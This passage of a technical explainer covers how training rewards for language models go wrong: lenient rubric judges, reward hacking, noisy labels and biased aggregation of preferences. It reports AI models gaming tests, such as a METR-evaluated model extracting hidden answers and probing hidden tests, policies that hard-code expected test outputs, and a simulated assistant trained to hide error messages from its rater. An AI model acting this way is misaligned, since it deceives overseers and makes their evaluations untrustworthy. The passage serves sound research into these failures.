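with the minus signs removed from the negative weights. Take a prompt about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for listing other warning signs, and it has a weight of −3 for recommending a drug without a caution. An answer that mentions the ambulance, omits the warning signs and recommends no drug earns (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. If the judge wrongly credits the warning signs, the answer earns 1.0. Should the other answers average 0.9, the correct score makes this answer less likely and the mistaken one makes it more likely. One misread criterion has reversed the direction of the update.

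People's intentions shape the reward at the first step, at the second if a person writes or reviews the criteria, and in the choice of formula. At the third step, the judge has to decide how clear a "clear statement" must be, usually without anyone checking the result.

Some developers let the judge decide how much each criterion counts. In the Rubrics as Rewards method (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), a judge can read the whole rubric and return one overall rating. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, and its judges receive the criteria without weights. A designer who considers calling an ambulance more than twice as important as listing symptoms therefore cannot be sure that the judge agrees.

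### Different judges with the same rubric

Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical and science questions with five different judges in turn, keeping the rubrics the same. They then scored the models trained on medical questions on HealthBench, a set of health questions with its own rubrics. The untrained model scored 0.257, and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The choice of judge therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, about as much as the model gained from training with the least effective judge.

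To see why judges differ, the researchers examined outputs that GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, paired as judges in extra training runs, rated very differently. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the policy's answer argued that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and the DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. Another answer correctly named the hormone motilin but left out a term that the rubric also required. GPT-4o-mini rated that answer 4.00, and the DeepSeek model rated it 2.63.

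Neither rubric was ambiguous, so these high ratings are errors by the written standard. The researchers' filter removed 25.35% of the 25,600 training outputs from four such runs because their ratings differed too much. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of the removed cases, which suggests that it applies rubrics more leniently. Because only the differences between answers matter, leniency is harmless if it raises every rating by the same amount, but it does harm when it favours answers that omit or contradict a criterion over those that comply.

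#### Combining the judges

Liu and colleagues tried three ways of using two judges at once. The first was a plain average. The second weighted each judge by its confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the ratings 1 to 5. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 1 and 5. The plain average is 3.5. Each judge's weight is 1 / (1 + the variance of its ratings), so the first judge, with a variance of 0, has a weight of 1, and the second, with a variance of 4, has a weight of 0.2. The weighted average is 3.83.

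Their third technique was to drop disputed outputs. When the two ratings differed by more than a set amount, for example 1.2 points on the five-point scale, the program replaced the output's reward with the average for the remaining outputs for that prompt, so the update made the disputed output neither more nor less likely.

Averaging alone did not help. A policy trained on the average of Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.7%, between the results for the two judges separately. Dropping disputed outputs raised this to 34.7%. Confidence weighting with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini gave 33.0%, or 36.4% when disputed outputs were also dropped. GPT-4o-mini had also graded the HealthBench answers, so Liu and colleagues regraded them with a model from another family.

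| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4o-mini (%) | Same answers, graded by GLM-5.3-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 | 28.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed outputs dropped | 34.68 | 32.18 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed outputs dropped | 36.35 | 35.45 |

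The last combination scored highest with both graders. The policy trained by GPT-4o-mini alone scored about 3 points lower when another model graded it, so part of its apparent gain probably came from fitting GPT-4o-mini's standards more closely.

The evidence for dropping disputed outputs is less consistent than these scores suggest. With Gemini and DeepSeek, on a smaller set of prompts, dropping about 5% of outputs raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 14% lowered it to 0.251. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of this variation. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward and the second judge only identified disputes, the gain was 0.3 points. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

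#### Biases that judges share

None of these methods can detect a bias that both judges share. Suppose a short answer and a long one both deserve a 3, and each judge gives the long one a 4. The average is 4, and since the judges agree, the filter keeps the output. Training then favours long answers. Liu and colleagues caution about this limit but did not measure it. They also warn that the filter could remove an output in which one judge correctly detected a danger the other missed.

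There is some evidence that judges share faults. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Across all these mistakes, 36.0% came from accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, 34.6% from crediting something the answer had implied or left out, and 29.4% from accepting a related idea or a matching topic in place of the exact claim.

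Answer length shows a similar pattern. In the study by Liu and colleagues, answers to a sample of 1,000 prompts averaged 1,610 characters before training. Training roughly doubled or tripled that average with each of the four judges for which the study reports lengths. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, 97% of answers reached the 4,000-character limit. Longer answers can satisfy more criteria, so some of the increase may come from the rubrics and some from the judges. The extra length was not needed for quality, at least with GPT-4o-mini as judge, since a length penalty cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815 while the score rose slightly.

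### When the test is applied exactly as written

A different kind of failure can occur even when the judge or test program makes no mistake. Suppose a developer wants a program that puts any list of numbers in order, and sets the reward to the share of three tests that the program passes. Policy A writes a program that sorts lists correctly but crashes on an empty list, which is one of the tests, so it receives a reward of 2/3. Policy B writes a program that stores the three expected answers and returns them when given the test lists. It receives a reward of 1, although its program can't sort any other list.

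Policy B has engaged in reward hacking, since it gained a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. An older and overlapping term is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compare it to a student copying another's homework to get the right answers.

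The fault here is in the specification, because the tests do not cover what the developer wanted. The measurement is sound, since each expected answer is correct and the test program compared the outputs accurately. A perfect examiner applying the same standard would remove a measurement fault, such as a wrong answer key, but would still give policy B full marks on these three tests. To fix this, the developer has to change the standard, for example by testing each program on new lists that the policy has never seen.

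By the same distinction, this reward is an error by the standard the developer was trying to apply, rather than an intended judgement. She wrote the tests herself, but she would withdraw the reward if she saw the stored answers. She made the error when she chose the tests.

#### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical version. Write J₁ for a policy's average total reward under the reward that training uses (the *proxy*), and J₂ for its average total under the reward that expresses what people want (the *true* reward). The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

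J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A policy can therefore score higher on the proxy while scoring lower on the true reward. In the sorting example, π is policy A and π′ is policy B. The definition concerns the two reward functions, so it leaves open whether a system comes to pursue the score itself.

An incomplete reward is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values those two rooms more. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. It gives some sets equal scores when she prefers one of them, but a set with a higher proxy score is never worth less to her.

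That safety depends on the robot never choosing at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them values every policy equally. Language models choose their words with probabilities, so a useful proxy that differs at all from the true ranking will probably be hackable in this sense.

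Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts tiny reversals, as well as reversals between policies that training would never reach. The theorem covers only environments with a finite number of situations and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. This definition considers only proxies that are correlated with the true reward. It counts a proxy as hackable if the policy that scores highest on the proxy scores lower on the true reward than a reference policy, such as the policy before training.

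A hackable reward may cause no trouble in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards for several environments and found reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

#### Separating bad judges from bad rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two kinds of fault in rubric training. To find the judge's mistakes, they had a panel of three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

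With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end of training, the panel did not find most of what the policy appeared to have newly learned. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward kept rising. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and did not grow.

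A better judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong judges compare answers without a rubric. These judges preferred the model from before training, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content and covered too little of what else could go wrong. That is a fault in the specification, though the evidence linking these declines to the rubrics' criteria is correlational, and judges without a rubric have their own biases.

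Researchers are also trying to detect these faults during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A consistent difference in generosity between the judges produces a constant gap in their scores, so a widening gap is the sign of hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that puts known biases into the judge, so researchers know in advance what the policy might exploit.

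Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as training teaches the policy to follow the rubric unprompted. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking or began to grow midway through training, while the judge's scores continued to rise.

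#### How often current models exploit tests

How often current models engage in reward hacking depends on the tasks, the instructions and what counts as cheating. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, but it did not publish the rate (METR, 2026). METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

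The cheating was common enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. When METR left out the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

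OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. The evaluation tested a finished model, so it does not show which rewards, if any, taught the model to cheat. Using such tests as training rewards would still be risky. METR reviewed the runs and could mark the cheating as failure, but a program that checked only the final result would have rewarded it.

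## Rewards that are mistaken

A program can reward the wrong output by correctly applying a badly written test, but many wrong rewards come from applying the standard incorrectly. The harm these errors do depends less on how many there are than on whether they follow a pattern the model can learn.

### Where scoring goes wrong

The simplest error is a slip. A rater prefers the leaflet that names Canberra but clicks on the other one because she is tired or has mixed up left and right. Such slips depend little on the content of the answers.

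A rater may also choose exactly as she means to but be unable to judge. She may know too little chemistry, have two minutes for a forty-page contract, or see only a summary of work that an AI system did out of her sight. These errors do depend on the answers, because a false answer that looks right attracts more of them than one that looks wrong. (Raters who knowingly reward agreement are a separate matter.)

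Automatic verifiers can give mistaken rewards when the answer keys people write for them are wrong. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of automatic rewards and their errors. They report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a common set of programming problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions. In one study, researchers tried to build a deliberately wrong answer key from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, but 16.4% of those answers were correct because the original key was incomplete or the check had failed.

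The code that compares an answer with the key can fail too. A program that matches text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones. On general science questions they reject between 42% and 65%. One checker instead accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Language models used as judges tend to accept wrong answers too often, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

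Most of these rates come from fixed sets of answers, but a policy's answers change as it trains. One verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A developer who measures a verifier's error rate before training may therefore underestimate the rate later in training.

### Why random and systematic errors differ

Suppose answer A is better than answer B, with a true score gap of 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters who make no mistakes prefer A 88% of the time. Now suppose that slips reverse 20% of the labels at random. A wins if the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does:

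0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.73

A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap of log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. The gap has halved, but A is still ahead. For any slip rate e,

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (true share − ½)

As long as the slip rate e is below 50%, random slips pull every preference towards a tie but don't turn a majority into a minority. Chance can still reverse the result in a small sample, but collecting more comparisons solves that. If two answers are closely matched and the slip rate is 20%, a developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect the preference as they would without slips (1 / 0.6², where 0.6 is 1 − 2e).

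The result is different if A is a careful true answer and B is a confident false one. The raters want accuracy but can't check the facts, and B wins 60% of the comparisons. The learned gap is now log(0.40 / 0.60), or about −0.4, so the reward model ranks the false answer higher. Further comparisons from the same raters only make that ranking more certain.

#### Correcting for random slips

A developer who knows the slip rate can solve the equation above for the true share:

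true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, correcting an observed share of 73% recovers the original 88%. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) adds a correction for randomly flipped labels to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss function cancels the effect of these flips on average. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, the corrected version handled noisy labels better than ordinary DPO.

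One loss with this property is

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the label as given − e × loss on the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

The subtracted term offsets what the reversed labels add to the loss. If each label is correct with probability 1 − e and reversed with probability e, the average corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels.

The table applies the correction, with a slip rate of 20%, to both examples.

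| | A's observed share | Learned gap | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips on 20% of labels | 73% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Raters who believe a false answer | 40% | −0.4 | −0.7 |

In the second case the correction makes things worse. It is based on the assumption that slips have hidden part of a real preference, so it enlarges whichever preference appears in the labels, which here is the preference for the false answer. The developer could recover the true figure of 88% only if she knew that raters misjudge this kind of pair 63% of the time. She could measure that rate only by finding out which answers are false, and then she could correct the labels directly. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers, which amounts to a slip rate of 5%, has the same limit.

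#### The same calculation for verifiers

For a verifier that gives a reward of 1 or 0, let a be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and b the share of correct answers that it rejects. A correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the average advantage of being correct is

1 − a − b

A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has an advantage of 0.7, the difference between the two rates. If its errors are random, then in theory the model learns more slowly when the advantage is above zero, learns nothing when it is zero, and gets worse when it is below zero.

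Experiments broadly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The model still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although by the formula it should have kept an advantage of 0.4. In another study, reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered scores by between 3.0 and 4.7 points.

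Patterned errors can do far more damage than random ones. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A third fault, which rewarded its trigger only half the time, did not spread. They found that the damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward the trigger earned. A checker that rarely errs at first can therefore still do serious damage if the model can learn to cause the error.

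### When raters see only part of what happened

A rater can prefer a confident false answer because they can't check it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses the effects of such ratings in RLHF when the policy has full information about its task and the rater doesn't. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads a log of the results. The assistant can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log.

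The rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but each attempt's score is how good it looks to her. This apparent value is the average value of the attempts that could have produced what she saw, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Ordinary RLHF treats the apparent value as the real value, so with enough comparisons it favours the policy that looks best on average.

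To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user will discover it later. Making no attempt is worth 0. If the log contains no message, the assistant may have hidden a failure or may never have tried. The rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid a failure, so she estimates the value of a log with no message at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

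If half of all installations succeed, an assistant that leaves errors visible is worth 2.5 on average and looks worth the same to the rater. One that hides them is worth (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 but looks worth (10 − 0.6) / 2 = 4.7. Training will therefore select the assistant that hides errors. The incentive disappears only if the rater thinks that more than 83% of silent logs conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues simulated an example of this form, and the trained policy stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

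The rater's high scores for logs with missing messages are errors by her own standard, because she would withdraw them if she saw those messages. Telling her to take more care wouldn't help, since she applied her standard sensibly to what she could see.

#### What the theory proves

Define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which the rater overrates what it does, counting zero when she doesn't. Its underestimation error is the same for underrating. Then

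apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can fail relative to a comparison policy. It shows *deceptive inflation* if it raises the overestimation error and looks better, and *overjustification* if it lowers the underestimation error but is truly worth less. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. His adviser is better informed, but a short summary would have made the hour more useful.

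The theorem compares a policy that looks best but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. The first policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the second. Its overestimation error must therefore be larger (deceptive inflation), its underestimation error smaller (overjustification), or both.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that training has learned the apparent values exactly, as it could with unlimited comparisons, and found a policy that maximises them. Real training meets these conditions only approximately. The theorem does not require an intention to deceive, because the definition covers only the effect on the rater's estimates. The examples are tiny simulations, but Lang and colleagues also cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF produced deceptive behaviour when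 evaluators had a partial view or too little time.

If the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, the apparent and true values would agree on average. In the example, she would learn that a silent log always means a hidden failure. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters the current version of a system before each round of comparisons, which would bring them closer to this ideal.

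#### Allowing for what the rater could not see

A learner could instead infer what the rater wants by accounting for her limited view. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, giving the learner the rater's exact beliefs. The learner found the best policy in three.

The fourth case failed because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's choices reveal only the average value she gives to those two outcomes, so they can't be used to infer whether she minds the suppression. In other cases her choices determine all the values, and a small error in the assumptions about her beliefs then causes only a small error in the inferred goal. Developers don't know raters' beliefs, which also differ from person to person. Developers could combine many cheap ratings based on a partial view with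 a few expensive ones based on a full view.

### Why choices alone cannot identify a mistake

The calculations so far assumed that raters wanted the true answer. But if a confident false answer wins 60% of comparisons, the labels alone can't show whether the raters wanted accuracy and were misled or wanted a confident tone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). For any such person we can imagine another with the opposite goal, −R, and a planner that also works in reverse. Write −p for this planner, which does with any goal what p would do with its opposite. Then

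(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A chess player who wants to win and plays brilliantly makes the same move in every position as one who wants to lose but always chooses the worst move for losing. Watching more games therefore won't show which goal a player has.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a person's goal and planner. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so the player who wants to lose is almost as simple to describe as the one who wants to win. Among the simplest accounts of all are one in which the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and one in which she wants exactly whatever she does and so never makes a mistake.

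A realistic account would have to specify a person's biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what they will pay for chocolate compared with wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this detail makes it longer than the absurd accounts. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic account is very short.

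Calling a label an error requires an assumption from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and note that people must share many of them, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The test for an intended judgement, which is to show the rater the facts and ask again, makes the normative assumption that her informed answer counts for more than her first one. Few people would dispute this when the question is about the capital of Australia, but it is less secure for questions of tone or values, since even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

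The slip rate raises the same problem. If A wins 73% of the time, the true gap could be 2 with a slip rate of 20%, or 1 with no slips. A developer could look at the most one-sided pairs to tell these cases apart. With a slip rate of 20%, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so a ceiling at 80% would suggest slips. But this assumes that the 20% of raters who chose the other answer didn't sincerely prefer it.

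### Answer thrashing in Claude Opus 4.6

In mathematics the outside assumption is easy to accept, because the designer of an answer key wants the correct answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes how a wrong key can lead to "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning during training swings back and forth between two answers.

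In the example Anthropic prints, the model has to find the area of a triangle. Its working reaches the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. The model derives 24 several times but keeps writing 48. Its text includes the line "I keep writing 48 by accident" and suggests that a demon is responsible. After deriving 24 once more, the model gives 48 as its final answer.

The correct answer is 24, but training had given a higher reward for 48 because the label was wrong. Anthropic often saw answer thrashing on problems with wrong labels and suggests that the memorised answer conflicted with correct reasoning. Its researchers traced the output "48" to an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. Another tool, which describes internal activity in words, produced an explanation that included "the standard answer is 48".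 These findings are good evidence that the model had memorised 48 as the answer to this problem, though they come from a single transcript.

A policy that usually applies the right method could still learn a wrong answer if the answer key is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 24 but the key rewards only 48, and the policy answers 24 seven times and 48 once. Training usually compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers, so the 48 is ahead by 1 and each 24 is behind by 1/7. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare mistake. If all eight answers had been 24, they would all have earned 0 and the wrong key would have had no effect.

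A wrong answer key for one problem is a systematic error because it rewards the same wrong answer every time, but the policy can't use it to earn rewards on other problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors tied to particular questions tend to reduce accuracy gradually or stay contained. In one study they report, even replacing the whole answer key with a model's own wrong answers lowered the MATH-500 score by only 9 points. This fits Anthropic's finding that answer thrashing did not appear in ordinary pilot use.

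Anthropic discusses the episodes in its assessment of model welfare because internal features associated with panic and frustration were active during some of them. The panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning with no visible distress. Answer thrashing might also help developers find wrong answer keys, since a problem may be worth checking if a model repeatedly derives one answer and writes another.

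### Random rewards that raised test scores

The formula for verifiers predicts that a policy should learn nothing about mathematics from rewards unrelated to correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported an exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured its gain on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
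|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| An answer matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| A particular format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Shao and colleagues also found that random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

#### How random rewards can have a direction

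Random rewards raise an output's probability about as often as they lower it, so their effects should cancel. Shao and colleagues trace the remaining effect to *clipping*, a common safeguard that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. With random rewards, clipping leaves a net push back toward the old probability when the new one has fallen below 80% of it or risen above 120%.

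*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.5, whose limits are 0.4 and 0.6. The policy can reach both. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the token can receive the push up but never the push down. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already very likely to write, whether or not it is right.

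According to Shao and colleagues, spurious rewards strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning by writing out computer code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, and scores went up because the model was good at solving problems this way. A model without a useful habit to strengthen would gain nothing from these rewards.

#### The reply about leaked test data

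Wu and colleagues propose a different explanation, that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained MATH-500 problems and their solutions. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the endings and answered 2% correctly.

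They then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability. If Qwen's mathematical skill alone explained the original result, random rewards should have helped here too.

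Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting point. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model scored much worse with the standard chat format than without it. Much of the apparent improvement therefore only restored the score the model could already reach without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar concern in a comparison of published scores with standard evaluations, and *Spurious Rewards* is first on their list of papers.

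The evidence for leaked test data is strong, but leaks may not explain every effect of random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction was included, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The strings contained no test problems to recall, so the instruction seems to have brought out something the models could already do. Under both explanations, the gain comes from what was already in the starting model, and *Spurious Rewards* likewise warns in its current abstract that such gains need not reflect real improvements in ability.

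A rising test score is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were correct. Training a second copy of the model with random rewards gives a useful comparison, provided the test problems are new. The same caution applies to the finding that Qwen2.5-7B still learned when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, because it comes from the same model family and the same test. But the model learned nothing when they reversed half of the rewards, so its learning at 40% probably depended on the correct information that remained.

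## How the judgements of many people become one score

Raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken, because they want different things. A wrong answer key or a misled rater, by contrast, usually involves a factual error. RLHF still fits one reward model to all the raters' choices, and that model can rank the answers in an order that no rater agrees with.

### What the record of a comparison leaves out

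*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. One example is who the rater is. An expert and a beginner may prefer different explanations, but the reward model learns from their choices as if one person had made them all.

The criterion can also be hidden. For one part of a well-known set of comparisons, Anthropic asked raters to choose the more helpful answer, and for the other part, the less harmful one. Developers who merge the two parts usually don't include in the reward model's input which question the rater was answering. Random mistakes also fit the definition, since the input doesn't show when a rater was tired.

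Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. They choose answers that leave it out, and each choice is sincere and correct for the person who makes it. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading time but may lead poorer students to miss the money they need for college.

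### An order that no rater holds

Suppose a user asks for comments on a short story. Answer A is blunt criticism, answer B mixes criticism with praise, and answer C is only praise. Sixty percent of the raters want candour and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% dislike bluntness and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of win rates |
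|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The sum in the last column is a form of the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival she ranks below it. B has the highest count, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The full order is B, A, C, and no rater ranks the answers that way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a fitted Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts. In this example, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but in the data B beats A only 40% of the time.

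B's lead is an aggregate pressure. If the developer showed the raters all the facts and asked again, they would make the same choices, and the reward model would learn the same scores.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The training program adjusts each answer's score until a small change in either direction would no longer reduce the loss. For every answer, this happens when

sum of predicted win rates against its rivals = sum of observed win rates against its rivals

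The reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time, but the observed rates are 40% and 100%. The predictions are wrong by about 18 percentage points in opposite directions, so the predicted and observed rates both add up to 1.4. One number per answer cannot reproduce all three win rates, so the best fit matches the sums but not the individual rates.

If one answer has a higher score than another, its predicted win rate against any third answer is also higher, and it should win more than half of their direct contests, so the sum of its predicted win rates is higher. Because the predicted sums equal the observed ones, the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts.

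The theorem holds when there are unlimited comparisons, every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and the reward model can give any answer any score. Adding a penalty for large scores, which some developers use to stabilise the fit, does not change the result.

The second condition matters a great deal in the story example. If raters saw A against B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would have equal scores, and if they saw it more than twice as often, A would lead. The developer could therefore change the winner by changing the mix of pairs, without changing anyone's opinion. She could also leave out C, which nobody ranks first, and A would then beat B 60% to 40%.

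*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. In the story example, by contrast, many raters judge the same pair and disagree. Real data sets fall between these two cases, because most pairs get few labels but the reward model also learns from similar pairs that other people judged.

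### How strongly people feel

A designer might want the answer that satisfies people most on average. To find it, she would need each answer's *utility* for each rater, a number measuring how much that rater values the answer. Comparisons do not provide these numbers.

Suppose the candour group values A at 10 and B at 9, while the others value A at 0 and B at 10. B averages 9.4 and A averages 6, so B, the Borda winner, is also best on average. Now suppose the candour group still values A at 10 but B at only 2, and the others care little either way, valuing A at 1 and B at 3. A averages 6.4 and B averages 2.4. If C stays in the same place in each ranking, the raters make identical choices in both cases, so the reward model puts B first in both.

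In the second case, B gets the highest score even though the majority and the average both favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example and prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are.

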